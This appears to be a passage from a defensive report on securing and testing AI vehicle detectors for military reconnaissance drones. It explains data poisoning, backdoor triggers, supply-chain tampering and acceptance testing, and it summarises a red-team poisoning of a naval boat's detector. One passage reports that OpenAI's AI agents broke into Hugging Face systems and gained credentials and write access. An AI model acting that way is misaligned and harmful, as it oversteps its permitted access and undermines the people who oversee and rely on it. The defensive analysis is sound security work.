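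The reconnaissance drone's inventory should give the training code, settings and computers their own row and owner. Two people should approve every change to the code, and the training computer should run only approved versions. For each run, a log should record the hashes of the dataset, code, settings, starting model and result. Nobody who can change the code should take part in deciding whether to accept the model.

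A second team could also repeat the training on separate computers from the same approved files. Two untampered runs rarely produce identical parameters, so a difference between the models' hashes would be little evidence of tampering. The teams can run both models on the same footage and examine the objects for which the outputs differ. This might expose tampering on one computer if the footage contains the trigger, but poisoned data would affect both models alike.

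Ukraine's defence ministry guards the footage at Avengers Labs, but someone who broke into a participating company could tamper with the company's training code without copying or changing any of the footage.

### Screening a million images

When poisoned images are rare, most of a screen's alarms can be false, as with a detector looking for rare military objects. Suppose a million images include 1,000 poisoned ones, and a screen catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the clean images. It flags 900 poisoned images and 9,990 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged images are poisoned, and 100 poisoned images remain in the training set. If half of the million were poisoned, as in TNO's test, about 99% of the images flagged by the same screen would be poisoned.

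The team could discard everything the screen flags and lose only 1.1% of its data, but a method that looks for unusual images will, among clean images, flag the unusual ones first. If the million images include 10,000 of snow and 3,000 of those are false alarms, the detector loses 30% of its snow images for training.

Checking the flagged images by hand is practical. Reviewers in the pedestrian study needed 38 seconds per box, so checking 10,890 images with one box each would take about 115 hours. A second screen could move the most suspicious images to the top of the review list. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag 810 of the 900 poisoned images again and only about 100 of the clean ones. In practice, two screens often make errors on the same unusual images, so the gain would be smaller.

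Provenance records, which show who supplied each image, help more. If all 1,000 poisoned images came from one contributor who supplied 5,000 in total, the screen would flag 940 of that contributor's images, or 19%, compared with 1% of everyone else's. The team could then quarantine all 5,000, including the 100 poisoned images that the screen missed. An attacker can spread the images over many accounts, but that takes more effort and more false identities.

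*RPP* (2026) describes a screening method with a certificate, meaning a mathematical guarantee that holds under stated assumptions. The method addresses attackers who supply data but have no access to training, so the guarantee does not cover an insider who changes the training code.

### Repair, inspection and voting

Other defences start from the trained model. They need different things from the buyer and miss different attacks.

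| Defence | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data screening | The training data and some images known to be clean | Unfamiliar alterations, false labels on genuine pictures, tampering with training |
| Clean fine-tuning, or further training on trusted images | The model's parameters and usually a hundred or more trusted images | Backdoors that survive the extra training |
| Model inspection | Clean images and access to the model's raw output or parameters | Backdoors that do not fit the scanner's assumptions |
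| Ensembles, in which several models vote | Separate training data and much more computing power | Anything that most of the models learned from a shared source |

Ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor. In the repair study by Dunnett and colleagues, attacks still had median success rates of 94.5% on everyday photographs and 65.3% on traffic signs after the best standard fine-tuning or pruning (removing suspect parts of the network). A repair method designed for detectors lowered these rates to 16.3% and 3.7%, using 500 and 100 trusted images respectively. With a quarter as many images, the rates were 26.9% and 10.8%.

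The repair lowered the detector's average precision by up to a tenth. It also worked less well against backdoors that hide objects, with 38% and 25% of the objects still disappearing. The study does not cover invented objects. A programme that has the original data would usually do better to remove the poisoned examples and retrain from a trusted starting model, since after fine-tuning it would not know how much of the backdoor remains.

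Model inspection tries to establish whether a model has a backdoor. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, count the classes among a detector's candidate boxes before the final filtering. On clean images, the class shares from a model without a backdoor should resemble those in its training data. For example, if the training objects were 50% cars, 30% trucks and 20% tanks, shares of 48%, 31% and 21% would be unremarkable, but 35%, 50% and 15% would be suspicious. They measure the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical shares and about 0.69 for shares with no overlap. It is about 0.0002 in the first case and 0.021 in the second.

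This method was right 97% of the time on average across 288 models. An older scanner, ODSCAN, classified every model as clean, so it scored 50% in tests where half the models had a backdoor. ODSCAN searches for a small trigger that turns one particular class into another, whereas these attacks affected whole scenes. A clean scan report is therefore of little use unless the supplier also states which attacks the scanner can detect.

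The 97% figure is somewhat optimistic because Wang and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the best accuracy on the same models, and they kept only backdoors that worked very well. On further attacks and detectors, the average AUROC was 0.87. The method also needs the true number of training objects in each class. If someone has falsified many labels, the official counts are wrong in the same way, and the comparison may become less sensitive.

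The available evidence for voting comes from running one model on several versions of an image. ODPure distorts each image in many ways, restores the copies with a generative model, runs the detector on all of them and keeps the boxes on which the results agree. Real objects tend to remain detectable after the distortions, while a trigger works in some copies and fails in others. In one test on COCO by Zeng and colleagues, ODPure reduced the success rate of a renaming attack to 1.5% and raised average precision on the attacked images from 0.4% to 52.0%. The method needs no access to the training data or the model's parameters.

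So many steps are unlikely to fit into the 33 milliseconds that an onboard computer has for each video frame. A ground station could use the method on recorded footage or on single images before an operator relies on them.

If three models are trained on separate collections and an attacker has poisoned only one, the two clean models can outvote the third. This advantage disappears if all three start from the same pretrained model or are trained on copies of the same clips. Splitting one archive into three also leaves each model with fewer examples of rare vehicles, so a programme might gain protection against a backdoor but lose recall on the objects it most needs to identify.

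## Checking models, software and firmware from outside suppliers

Giving each voting model a separate origin is hard because developers save time and money by starting from the same public models and libraries. A detection library contains the code that prepares images, trains the model and draws boxes around detected objects. Ultralytics, one of the most popular, supplies YOLO detectors of the kind that Ukrainian developers adapt. It had almost 60 million downloads by December 2024, according to *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* by the security expert Bruce Schneier.

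Much of the aircraft also comes from outside suppliers. Russia and Ukraine both fly civilian drones made by the Chinese company DJI, which arrive with finished flight software. Companies that design their own drones still buy circuit boards and radios. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update* (2025) reports a Ukrainian finding that one Russian drone carried a Chinese copy of an Australian radio module.

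### How a fault gets past clean training data

A detector could be faulty even if every training image is correctly labelled and the whole archive is signed, because other software processes each frame before the detector receives it. The frame passes through the camera's firmware (the software stored on a device that runs its hardware) and then through a library that resizes it and arranges its colours. Some libraries list a pixel's colours as red, green, blue and others as blue, green, red. If an update switches the order, a red civilian truck reaches the detector as a blue one, and accuracy may drop even though the training data hasn't changed. The library also discards low-scoring detections, so an update that raises the default threshold removes vehicles from the operator's screen.

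The NSA warns that inaccurate training data can compromise both a pretrained model and every later model built on it. Ordinary further training often does not remove a backdoor.

Libraries and firmware are also programs, which can do anything the computer permits. In December 2024, someone inserted code into four releases of the Ultralytics library. The code downloaded and ran cryptocurrency-mining software whenever a user created a YOLO model, according to *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws. The miner stole computing power, but other code inserted the same way could have copied footage, or changed labels after the team had verified the archive's signatures.

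### Identifying the part and its maker

The buyer first records the maker, product name and version of each part, and the hash of each file. The name printed on a part is weak evidence of who made it. A copied radio module may work as well as the original, but the original maker's test results and security fixes do not cover it. The buyer can ask the maker to confirm the module's serial number and can compare its circuit board with one bought directly from the factory.

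The buyer of a model also has to identify any parent model it was adapted from, because a buyer who looks up only the adapted model's name may miss a warning about its parent. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face, the largest public model store. It found 3,757 of these, or 22%, named in the code of at least one public project, and 419 further models that developers had adapted from flagged ones. One flagged text classifier had more than 655,000 downloads and 24 models adapted from it, some of which kept its unsafe file format. The study overstates the danger somewhat, since a scanner's flag does not prove malice and a model's name in a project's code does not prove that anyone ran it.

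Even a known supplier may have insecure computers. *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025), from the security company ESET, describes attacks on three defence manufacturers in Central and Southeastern Europe by a group aligned with North Korea. One makes at least two drone models used in Ukraine, and another, according to SecurityWeek, develops drone software. ESET thinks the attackers mainly wanted designs and manufacturing know-how, and it does not report that they altered any product. But their malware gave them full control of infected computers, so they could probably have changed files as well as copied them.

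The attackers hid their code in altered copies of legitimate open-source programs. The manufacturers could have made this harder by letting staff computers run only programs whose origin and signature the security team had verified. A customer's checks come too late to prevent such a theft, though they might reveal a product that an intruder had changed.

### Verifying the signature

A model usually consists of several files, including its parameters and settings. The signing software computes a hash of each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The buyer must get the maker's public key, or the identity that should appear in the signature, from somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder who controls that page could replace both the model and the key.

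Model signing is recent. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It uses a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the specification in June 2025. OpenSSF says it has also worked with Kaggle, Google's model store, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload.

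Automatic signing is convenient, but it doesn't happen until the model is uploaded. If someone replaces the model between the end of training and the upload, the signature covers the replacement. A maker should therefore sign the model as soon as training ends, on the computer that trained it.

Signatures also don't protect users who ignore them. Nguyen and colleagues examined how 817 public projects load flagged models and found no sign of a provenance check in any of the recurring loading patterns. Some developers had turned off the protections their software offered.

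A verified signature shows only who released a model and that nobody has changed it since. A maker can sign a model that contains a backdoor, knowingly or not. Google (2023) acknowledged this limit when it proposed model signing, and recommended adding a record of how the model was built.

In the Ultralytics case, a buyer who rejected every release without a provenance record would have blocked two of the compromised versions but installed two others. According to *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) by PyPI, the public store that distributed the library, versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 went out through the project's normal publishing process. They had genuine provenance records even though they contained the mining code. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no such records, and no matching activity appeared in the project's source code.

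### Reading the bill of materials

A bill of materials lists the datasets, models, libraries and other parts used to build a system. It is most useful after someone discovers a fault. When the Ultralytics problem became public, an organisation with bills for all its products could search them for the four version numbers. Without bills, it would have had to ask each supplier or inspect each computer.

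Governments now agree on much of what a bill of materials should contain, but they agree less about AI. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote in 2023 that bills of materials should cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). Yet CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), issued on 29 July with NSA and partners from many countries, adds no fields specific to AI. It adds a hash for each component and a signature by the bill's author. It also lets authors leave out files that are not code, so a supplier could meet the minimum without listing any training images.

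Guidance published on 12 May by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) fills much of this gap. Its fields for a model include the producer, a hash, known limitations and the earlier model it was adapted from, and a separate group of fields covers datasets. The guidance is voluntary. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to produce a bill of materials for software products, but it exempts products made exclusively for defence. A drone maker may therefore receive a bill of materials for a commercial autopilot but not for a military detector.

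Most public models do not come with enough information to fill in an AI bill of materials. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The bills scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness, and only 39% named a dataset.

| Part of the bill | Maximum points | Average share filled | Points earned |
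|---|---|---|---|
| Required structure | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| General metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Name, version, licence | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
| Model documentation, including datasets and limitations | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

These points add up to 57, and the generator then deducts a few for missing important fields. Most of the score comes from information that identifies the model, and little from how it was made. Every bill had all the required fields, so a buyer who checks only for a valid format would accept all 97,940. The study measures what makers had published in a form the generator could read. Some makers may have documented their datasets elsewhere, and a military supplier under contract could provide much more.

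CISA wants anyone who writes a bill of materials to mark missing information as either unknown or withheld. A supplier who withholds the name of a dataset might disclose it to a drone buyer under a confidentiality agreement, but one who does not know the name cannot investigate a suspected poisoning. The author's signature does not show that the bill is complete. For software, the buyer can use an analysis tool to look for components in the finished program that the bill omits, but no comparable tool can list the images used to train a model from its parameters.

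### Loading the part in isolation

Some model files can run code as soon as a computer opens them. Pickle, a common format in the Python programming language, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include commands unrelated to the model. Scanners look for such commands, but Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which disguised ones escaped detection. A buyer should therefore prefer a format that stores only numbers and basic descriptions, such as safetensors. This protects the computer that opens the file, but it does not remove a backdoor in the model's numbers.

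Staff should first load the software on a computer with no network connection, passwords or other valuable data. They should record which files the software opens, which addresses it tries to contact and how heavily it uses the processor. With Ultralytics, the attempted download when a user created a model would have been an obvious warning, even for the two releases with genuine provenance records. A clean result is weaker evidence than a warning, because malicious code can be written to run only after a certain date or on a particular type of computer.

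Datasets need the same precautions as models, software and firmware. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an intrusion had begun with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing computers. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Isolating dataset processing from the company's credentials and internal network would have limited the damage.

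The intruding AI agents reached internal datasets, service credentials and some source-code stores, and gained write access, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets, and verified its published software as clean. Dubach (2026) dates the activity to 9–13 July, so a drone maker who had recorded a model's hash before 9 July could confirm for itself that the model had not changed, while one who had kept only a link to the download page would have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

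### Rebuilding software from its source

With open-source software, the buyer can compile the source code and compare the hash of the resulting file with the hash of the supplier's version. The hashes should match if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and tools always produce the same file. Many programs need preparation before they build reproducibly, because the build process may insert the current date or a folder name, which changes the hash without changing what the program does.

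OSV's entry records that the mining code was in the released Ultralytics packages but not in the project's public source code. Comparing the packages with a clean build of that source would have exposed the difference in all four releases, including those with genuine provenance records. This is probably the strongest single check for that kind of attack, but it fails if the malicious code is already in the source or if both builds use the same corrupted tools.

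Models are much harder to rebuild than software, since the buyer rarely has the original dataset and repeated training runs seldom produce identical models. Closed firmware can be rebuilt only if the supplier lets an independent laboratory build it from the source. For a bought-in board, the buyer can ask the laboratory to read the firmware from the chip and compare its hash with that of the approved file, but this does not reveal a flaw in the chip itself.

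### Testing it and recording the approved version

Before approving a new library or firmware version, the team can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 stored frames, with the same model and settings. The detection boxes should match apart from small rounding differences. If the new version misses 30 vehicles that the old one detected, something has changed that the supplier's release notes may not mention. This comparison is quick, but it cannot reveal behaviour that none of the frames triggers, and it doesn't test whether the old version worked well.

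The team then records the approved version's hash, the evidence for each check and the person who accepted it. It keeps its own copy and configures its computers to install nothing else. PyPI recommends specifying exact versions and hashes for this reason. A team that had locked its installation to an earlier version of Ultralytics would have received none of the four bad releases. Waiting two weeks before considering any new release would also have avoided them, because OSV published its warning six days after the first bad release. That wait also delays security fixes, so urgent ones need a faster review.

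An intrusion in July 2025 shows why the approved copy should be stored away from the supplier's servers. A Russian volunteer group distributes modified firmware, called 1001, that removes the manufacturer's flight limits from DJI drones. Service centres install it from special laptops that get updates from the group's servers. Intruders reached the servers, displayed false messages on the laptops and shut the system down, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The developers told the centres to disconnect their laptops.

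Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, reports that the developers, by their own account, checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. If each centre had held a signed list of hashes of approved firmware, it could have checked the firmware itself on a separate, clean computer. The signing key would have to be kept off the distribution servers, since an intruder could otherwise sign a false list.

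The attack caused damage even though it did not alter the firmware. Based on the developers' claims, Shakirov estimates that the pause could have delayed 500 to 560 drones a day. The centres might have been able to keep working if they had stored approved copies of the firmware and clean laptops to install them. Checking before installation was especially important because owners could not remove the modified firmware afterwards.

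### Building, buying or adapting

The way a programme obtains its detector determines how many of these checks it can carry out.

| Route | What the programme can inspect | What remains hidden | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in-house | Its own images, labels, training code and test results | Flaws in outside libraries, tools and boards | Enough labelled images, staff and computers |
| Buy a closed product | Signature, behaviour in tests and whatever the supplier discloses | Usually the training data, source code and parameters | Dependence on the supplier for answers and repairs |
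| Adapt an open model | Parameters, public code and all the data it adds | Often the original training data | Doing every check without a supplier's help |

Building in-house gives the most control over the data, but a small team may label images badly or lack examples of rare vehicles, and its software still carries the risks of every library it uses. A closed product may come from a supplier with better data and more experience, and a contract can make that supplier responsible for faults. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) questions whether even the Pentagon can get the data it needs to examine such products and monitor their performance. If the world's largest military buyer has difficulty getting this data, a smaller country will have even less influence over suppliers.

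More people can check an open model for faults, but no one is required to. An enemy can also study it and may find weaknesses that remain after the model is adapted.

Adapting an open model is reasonable for the reconnaissance drone if the original maker has signed the model and named its datasets, and if the programme can retrain and test it on its own images. If no open model meets those conditions, a closed product may be safer, provided the supplier lets the buyer's testers run it on images the supplier has never seen.

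## Testing a model before acceptance

Even if a supplier agrees to a test on unseen images, those images may closely resemble the training images. Frames from the same flight look so alike that a detector trained on some of them can score well on the others by recognising the background. The value of an acceptance test therefore depends as much on where the images came from as on how many there are.

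### Who keeps the test images

Developers need some test images of their own to compare versions of a model and set its score threshold. If they pick the version that does best on those images, its result on them will be too high. Suppose 20 versions all have a true recall of 85%, and chance typically moves each measured recall up or down by 2 percentage points. The highest measured recall among the 20 will then average almost 89%.

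For the final decision, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent test set that shares no items with the developers' data and that the developers never receive. The programme appoints a trusted agent to help maintain the set, and the testers and the agent withhold it until the test. The set must represent real operations and include conditions missing from the training data. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, suggests buyers also ask whether an outside reviewer will examine the training and test data and, if not, why not.

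For the reconnaissance drone, the owner of the test images in the planning inventory acts as custodian. The developer hands over the finished model with its threshold fixed, and the custodian records the file's hash. The custodian then runs the model on the same type of computer the drone uses, because compressing a model to fit a small computer can change its results. The custodian gives the developer totals for each class and condition but no images. Even totals reveal a little about the test set, so the custodian should limit the number of attempts and keep adding images from new flights.

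### How leakage inflates a score

Leakage occurs when information about the test images reaches the model during training. The manual's ban on shared items does not prevent it, because two frames filmed a thirtieth of a second apart are different items that show the same scene.

Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, measured how the way images are split affects a detector's score on VisDrone, a public collection of 10,209 drone images from 288 video sequences in 14 cities. When they split the images at random, a small YOLO detector reached an average precision (AP) of 38.0 on the images held back from training, but 29.1 on a separate test set. When they kept each sequence and any similar-looking ones on the same side of the split, the detector scored 30.6 on the held-back images and 29.2 on the test set. The two detectors did about equally well on the test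 set, but the random split overstated AP by almost 9 points, compared with 1.4 for the grouped split.

*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) found a larger gap in thermal drone images of people. The 2,898 frames appear to come from only 39 recordings, all of which had frames in both the published training and test sets. A small detector found 32.7% of the people in the published test set, but only 12.3% when tested on recordings kept entirely out of training. The researchers call the comparison exploratory. They inferred each frame's recording from its identifier, and the two tests differ in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

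Exact copies are easier to find. In a modified release of HERIDAL, a collection of photographs from mountain searches, 66 of the 103 test images were byte-for-byte copies of training images. Comparing hashes would reveal such copies in seconds. Venkat and Anjali also found that some places had one code in the training set and a different code in the test set, which a hash comparison would not have revealed.

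Leakage also affects sensors other than cameras. A radio-signal classifier can succeed by recognising the recording instead of the drone, according to *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026). For acoustic detectors, *EchoHawk* (2026) recommends splitting the data by recording session.

Keeping training and test flights separate may not be enough, because two crews may film the same village a day apart. The reconnaissance drone's test images should therefore come from villages that are not in the training data. They should also be more recent than the training images, since the drone will have to work on scenes nobody has filmed yet. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) summarises Kapoor and Narayanan's classification of leakage, which includes leakage through time. Newly filmed test images are also safest for a pretrained model,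 which may have learned from public images.

### Results for each class and condition

Suppose the plan for the reconnaissance drone requires a recall of at least 85% in every condition, and the test gives these results:

| Condition | Military vehicles | Found | Recall | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland, April to October | 700 | 644 | 92% | 90% |
| Villages, April to October | 200 | 170 | 85% | 80% |
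| November, all terrain | 100 | 56 | 56% | 47% |
| All | 1,000 | 870 | 87% | 85% |

The lower limit is the lowest true recall reasonably compatible with the result, if the vehicles are independent of one another. The overall figure meets the requirement only because most of the vehicles were on farmland in the warmer months. The November result clearly fails. In villages the measured recall is exactly 85%, but the true figure could be as low as 80%, so the assessor needs to test more village vehicles before accepting the model for use there.

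Real detectors' results can vary even more, depending on what a person is wearing. Venkat and Anjali flew a drone at heights of 60 to 117 metres over a person who stayed still in earth-coloured clothing. The person was among a detector's 16 strongest reports in at most 7.5% of the samples. With a bright vest, the share was up to 100% at 90 metres. The groups of samples were small, but a single recall figure would have hidden this difference.

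Acceptance tests need a separate limit on false alarms. Venkat and Anjali also set a standard detector's threshold at one location so that it would give at most one false alarm per image. At new locations, it gave 1.7 per image in one run and 3.1 in another. Testers therefore have to count false alarms at locations where nobody has tuned the threshold.

In its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) warns against rewarding contractors for the wrong measure. Its example is a chemical-attack detector whose developers aim only to catch every attack, which can increase false alarms until the system is unusable. If a contract for a vehicle detector rewarded only recall, the detector would report more civilian vehicles as military for the same reason.

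Errors in the test labels make small differences between models unreliable. On COCO's original labels, a detector called RT-DETR scored 52.4 and a YOLO model scored 51.7. After Penquitt and colleagues completed the labels, RT-DETR scored 47.2 and the YOLO model 47.8. Most rankings stayed the same, so label errors matter mainly when two models have close scores. A supplier whose model wins by half a point has therefore not shown that the model is better.

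Wrong labels do more harm when testers are looking for rare failures. Suppose a test set has 3,000 vehicles labelled "civilian", of which 30 are really military. A perfect detector would flag those 30 as military and appear to have a false-flag rate of 1%. People therefore need to inspect every apparent failure before they count it.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

In the earlier example with 100 military objects among 10,000, a false-flag rate of 0.1% gave a precision of 90%, and a rate of 1% gave 48%. An assessor has to tell these two detectors apart. Suppose a tester shows a detector 300 civilian vehicles, picked independently, and it flags none of them. If the true false-flag rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For n trials without a failure:

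(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Running 300 trials without a failure can show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, which does not rule out the detector with a precision of 48%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and more if any fail.

| Failures seen | 95% upper limit after 300 trials | Trials needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
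| 0 | 1.0% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.1% | about 6,300 |

The tester has to set the number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good will understate the risk.

The trials also have to be independent, and consecutive frames are not. A detector that mistakes a parked tractor for a military truck in one frame will probably do so in the next 299, so ten seconds of video amount to little more than one trial. Suppose a detector made no error of a certain kind anywhere in VisDrone. The upper limit would depend heavily on what the tester counted:

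| What counts as one trial | Number of trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| An image | 10,209 | 0.03% |
| A video sequence | 288 | 1.0% |
| A city | 14 | 19% |

The limit in the first row is far too low, because images from one sequence resemble each other. The limit on the share of sequences with at least one error may be reasonable if the drone will fly over the same 14 cities, but a claim about new cities rests on only 14 trials. Venkat and Anjali calculated their margins of error from whole recordings and locations for the same reason.

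### Adversarial tests

These limits hold only if the drone encounters the same mix of situations in use as in the test. A backdoor breaks this condition because the enemy chooses when the trigger appears. If a trigger would appear by chance in one scene in a million, a random test of 3,000 scenes has a 0.3% chance of including it. A perfect score is therefore almost no evidence against a backdoor, even though the enemy could show the trigger on every flight.

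In adversarial testing, people try to make the system fail. The Department of Defense's manual requires survivability tests to include data poisoning, deceptive inputs and attempts to extract information from the model.

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) give an early public example in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*. They tested the AI of an experimental Royal Navy boat that the University of Plymouth operated. If the uncrewed boat lost contact with its operators, the AI took control and used a YOLO detector to avoid collisions. They poisoned a copy of the model, which behaved normally until a trigger came into view and then misclassified another vessel. The model would have passed an ordinary test set. If an attacker had also altered the test images and their labels, the misclassification could even have counted as correct, which is another reason to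 have different people collect and label the test set.

A large boat with a sabotaged model would have been dangerous in a busy port, so Walter and colleagues ran the riskiest tests on a much smaller boat with the same software and kept manual control of the throttle. The position of the sun changed the results. Salt and water drops on the camera housing seemed to weaken both normal recognition and the attack, although the team did not measure by how much. A laboratory test would probably have missed these effects. The team also found that the boat had no second type of sensor to check the camera, and that the station had not logged the AI module in its software records, which would make later fixes harder.

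Physical triggers worked less reliably than digital ones in the 2026 traffic-sign tests by Dunnett and colleagues, which also supports testing outdoors. But a red team that finds no weakness has ruled out only the attacks it tried.

### Simulation and field trials

Simulation lets testers repeat situations that are rare or too dangerous to stage, or change only the weather, as Lenhard and colleagues did. US policy requires testers to validate every simulation and have it accredited for a specific use, according to the Department of Defense's (2025) guidebook on testing autonomous systems. A simulator that predicts flight times well may still be useless for testing recognition in fog.

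Testers can check whether simulated fog is realistic enough by filming some real scenes in fog, recreating them in the simulator and comparing the model's results on both. If recall is 75% in the simulator but 55% on the real footage, results from the simulated fog cannot support acceptance. Adding more simulated scenes would not help, because they would all share the same fault. Nagy reports that unrealistic background noise in synthetic training data is a main cause of poor performance after deployment, and synthetic test data can have the same defect.

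A field trial tests the whole system, including its operators. In an operational test, independent evaluators watch representative users work in conditions as close as possible to combat, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

Civilian searches for missing people show how much worse a detector can perform in real use than on test data. Venkat and Anjali describe a detector that had a recall of 84% and a precision of 79% on the HERIDAL dataset. When researchers ran it on 18,759 frames from a real search, it produced no useful leads, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people. In newer research on images from a police search over forest, software that flags anything unusual had a precision below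 3.5%, and a YOLO detector failed altogether.

The Pentagon now plans to give more weight to field results, using performance in competitions, exercises and combat to decide which autonomous systems to expand and which to cut, according to an October 2026 letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat offers conditions that no test range can reproduce, but errors are hard to measure there because often nobody can go back to establish what the detector missed or misidentified. Any harm to civilians has also already happened by the time the records are reviewed. Combat records are therefore best used to improve later tests, after a model has passed its first ones.

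### An assurance case for one claim

After running several kinds of test, the assessor has to decide whether the combined results are enough. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose an assurance case, a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a claim is true. Several of them worked in the Pentagon's AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office (Soldier Systems, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

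Kapusta and colleagues' main claim for any system is that, within a defined scope, it will do what its owners intend without unacceptable risk. A programme's team first defines more specific claims and the evidence each one needs. It then tests and improves the system until the responsible people accept the case, and keeps the case up to date once the system is in service. Kapusta and colleagues set no acceptable level of performance or risk, so each programme has to choose its own.

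A short case for the reconnaissance drone could support the claim that, by day over farmland and villages, the detector labels fewer than 0.1% of civilian vehicles as military.

| Argument | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is low enough | No false reports on 3,000 civilian vehicles | The vehicles come from only 60 flights |
| The test was fair | Custody log; no place appears in both training and test data | Both sets follow the same labelling instructions |
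| The drone carries the tested model | Matching hash; test on the onboard computer | A camera update could change the images |
| The model has no backdoor | Supplier checks, data screening and adversarial tests | A new kind of trigger could escape all of them |

The case fails at its first argument because the vehicles are not independent. Those filmed on one flight share the same light, terrain and often the same village. With 3,000 independent vehicles, the upper limit on the rate of false reports would be 0.1%. If the assessor counts flights instead, the evidence shows only that fewer than about 5% of flights would produce a false report. The programme can fly more missions over new places, or make this weaker claim and ask whether commanders can accept it.

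More flights would not settle the last argument, so the programme has to limit the damage a backdoor could do. In this case, that means keeping the ban on strikes based on the drone's report alone.

### Restricting use to what was tested

Kapusta and colleagues agree with the common objection that nobody can test a detector in every situation. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* also calls comprehensive testing a challenge for many AI components. Ten types of vehicle, ten terrains, eight kinds of weather, six heights and five levels of light give 24,000 combinations. Testing each combination 3,000 times would take 72 million trials.

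Combinatorial testing, one of the methods the Pentagon's manual mentions, reduces the number of tests needed. A well-chosen set of somewhat more than 100 combinations can include every pair of conditions, such as fog with low light. It can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once.

The programme can approve the model only for the conditions in which it passed and forbid its use in all others. Based on the earlier results, the reconnaissance drone could fly over farmland from April to October, while the team collects more village images and keeps the drone grounded in November.

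A US memorandum of September 2026 takes a similar approach to systems that defend against drones. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders are also to weigh the risk of delay. That is reasonable when troops are under attack, but someone must enforce an end date for a temporary approval, or it becomes permanent and the missing tests are never done.

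A crew can easily enforce limits on date and height by checking them before take-off, but it may not notice that the enemy has begun using an unfamiliar truck. The Pentagon's guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes software that checks whether an input lies outside the tested range and, if so, switches to a simpler, more dependable method. Testers then have to show that the software recognises such inputs and switches in time.

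Restricting a model to approved conditions works less well against an enemy who adapts. The enemy can use new camouflage, or an object that carries a trigger, on approved farmland on a clear day in June, when every condition is met.

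## Checking mission data and live sensor inputs in flight

A detector can pass every test and still contribute to a false report, because the drone combines its output with information that the testers never saw. Retraining the detector would not correct errors in that information. Suppose the reconnaissance drone correctly recognises a military truck. If its satellite receiver is off by 300 metres, the report may place the truck in a schoolyard. If its map still shows a barracks where there is now a clinic, the operator sees a truck parked beside a military building.

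### Outdated maps and object lists

The best-documented recent case of outdated mission data involves missiles rather than drones. On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that US records listed as a naval facility. The strike killed nearly 200 people, including an estimated 120 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). An analyst had noted in 2019 that the site had changed, but in a digital tool not connected to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but no one updated that database.

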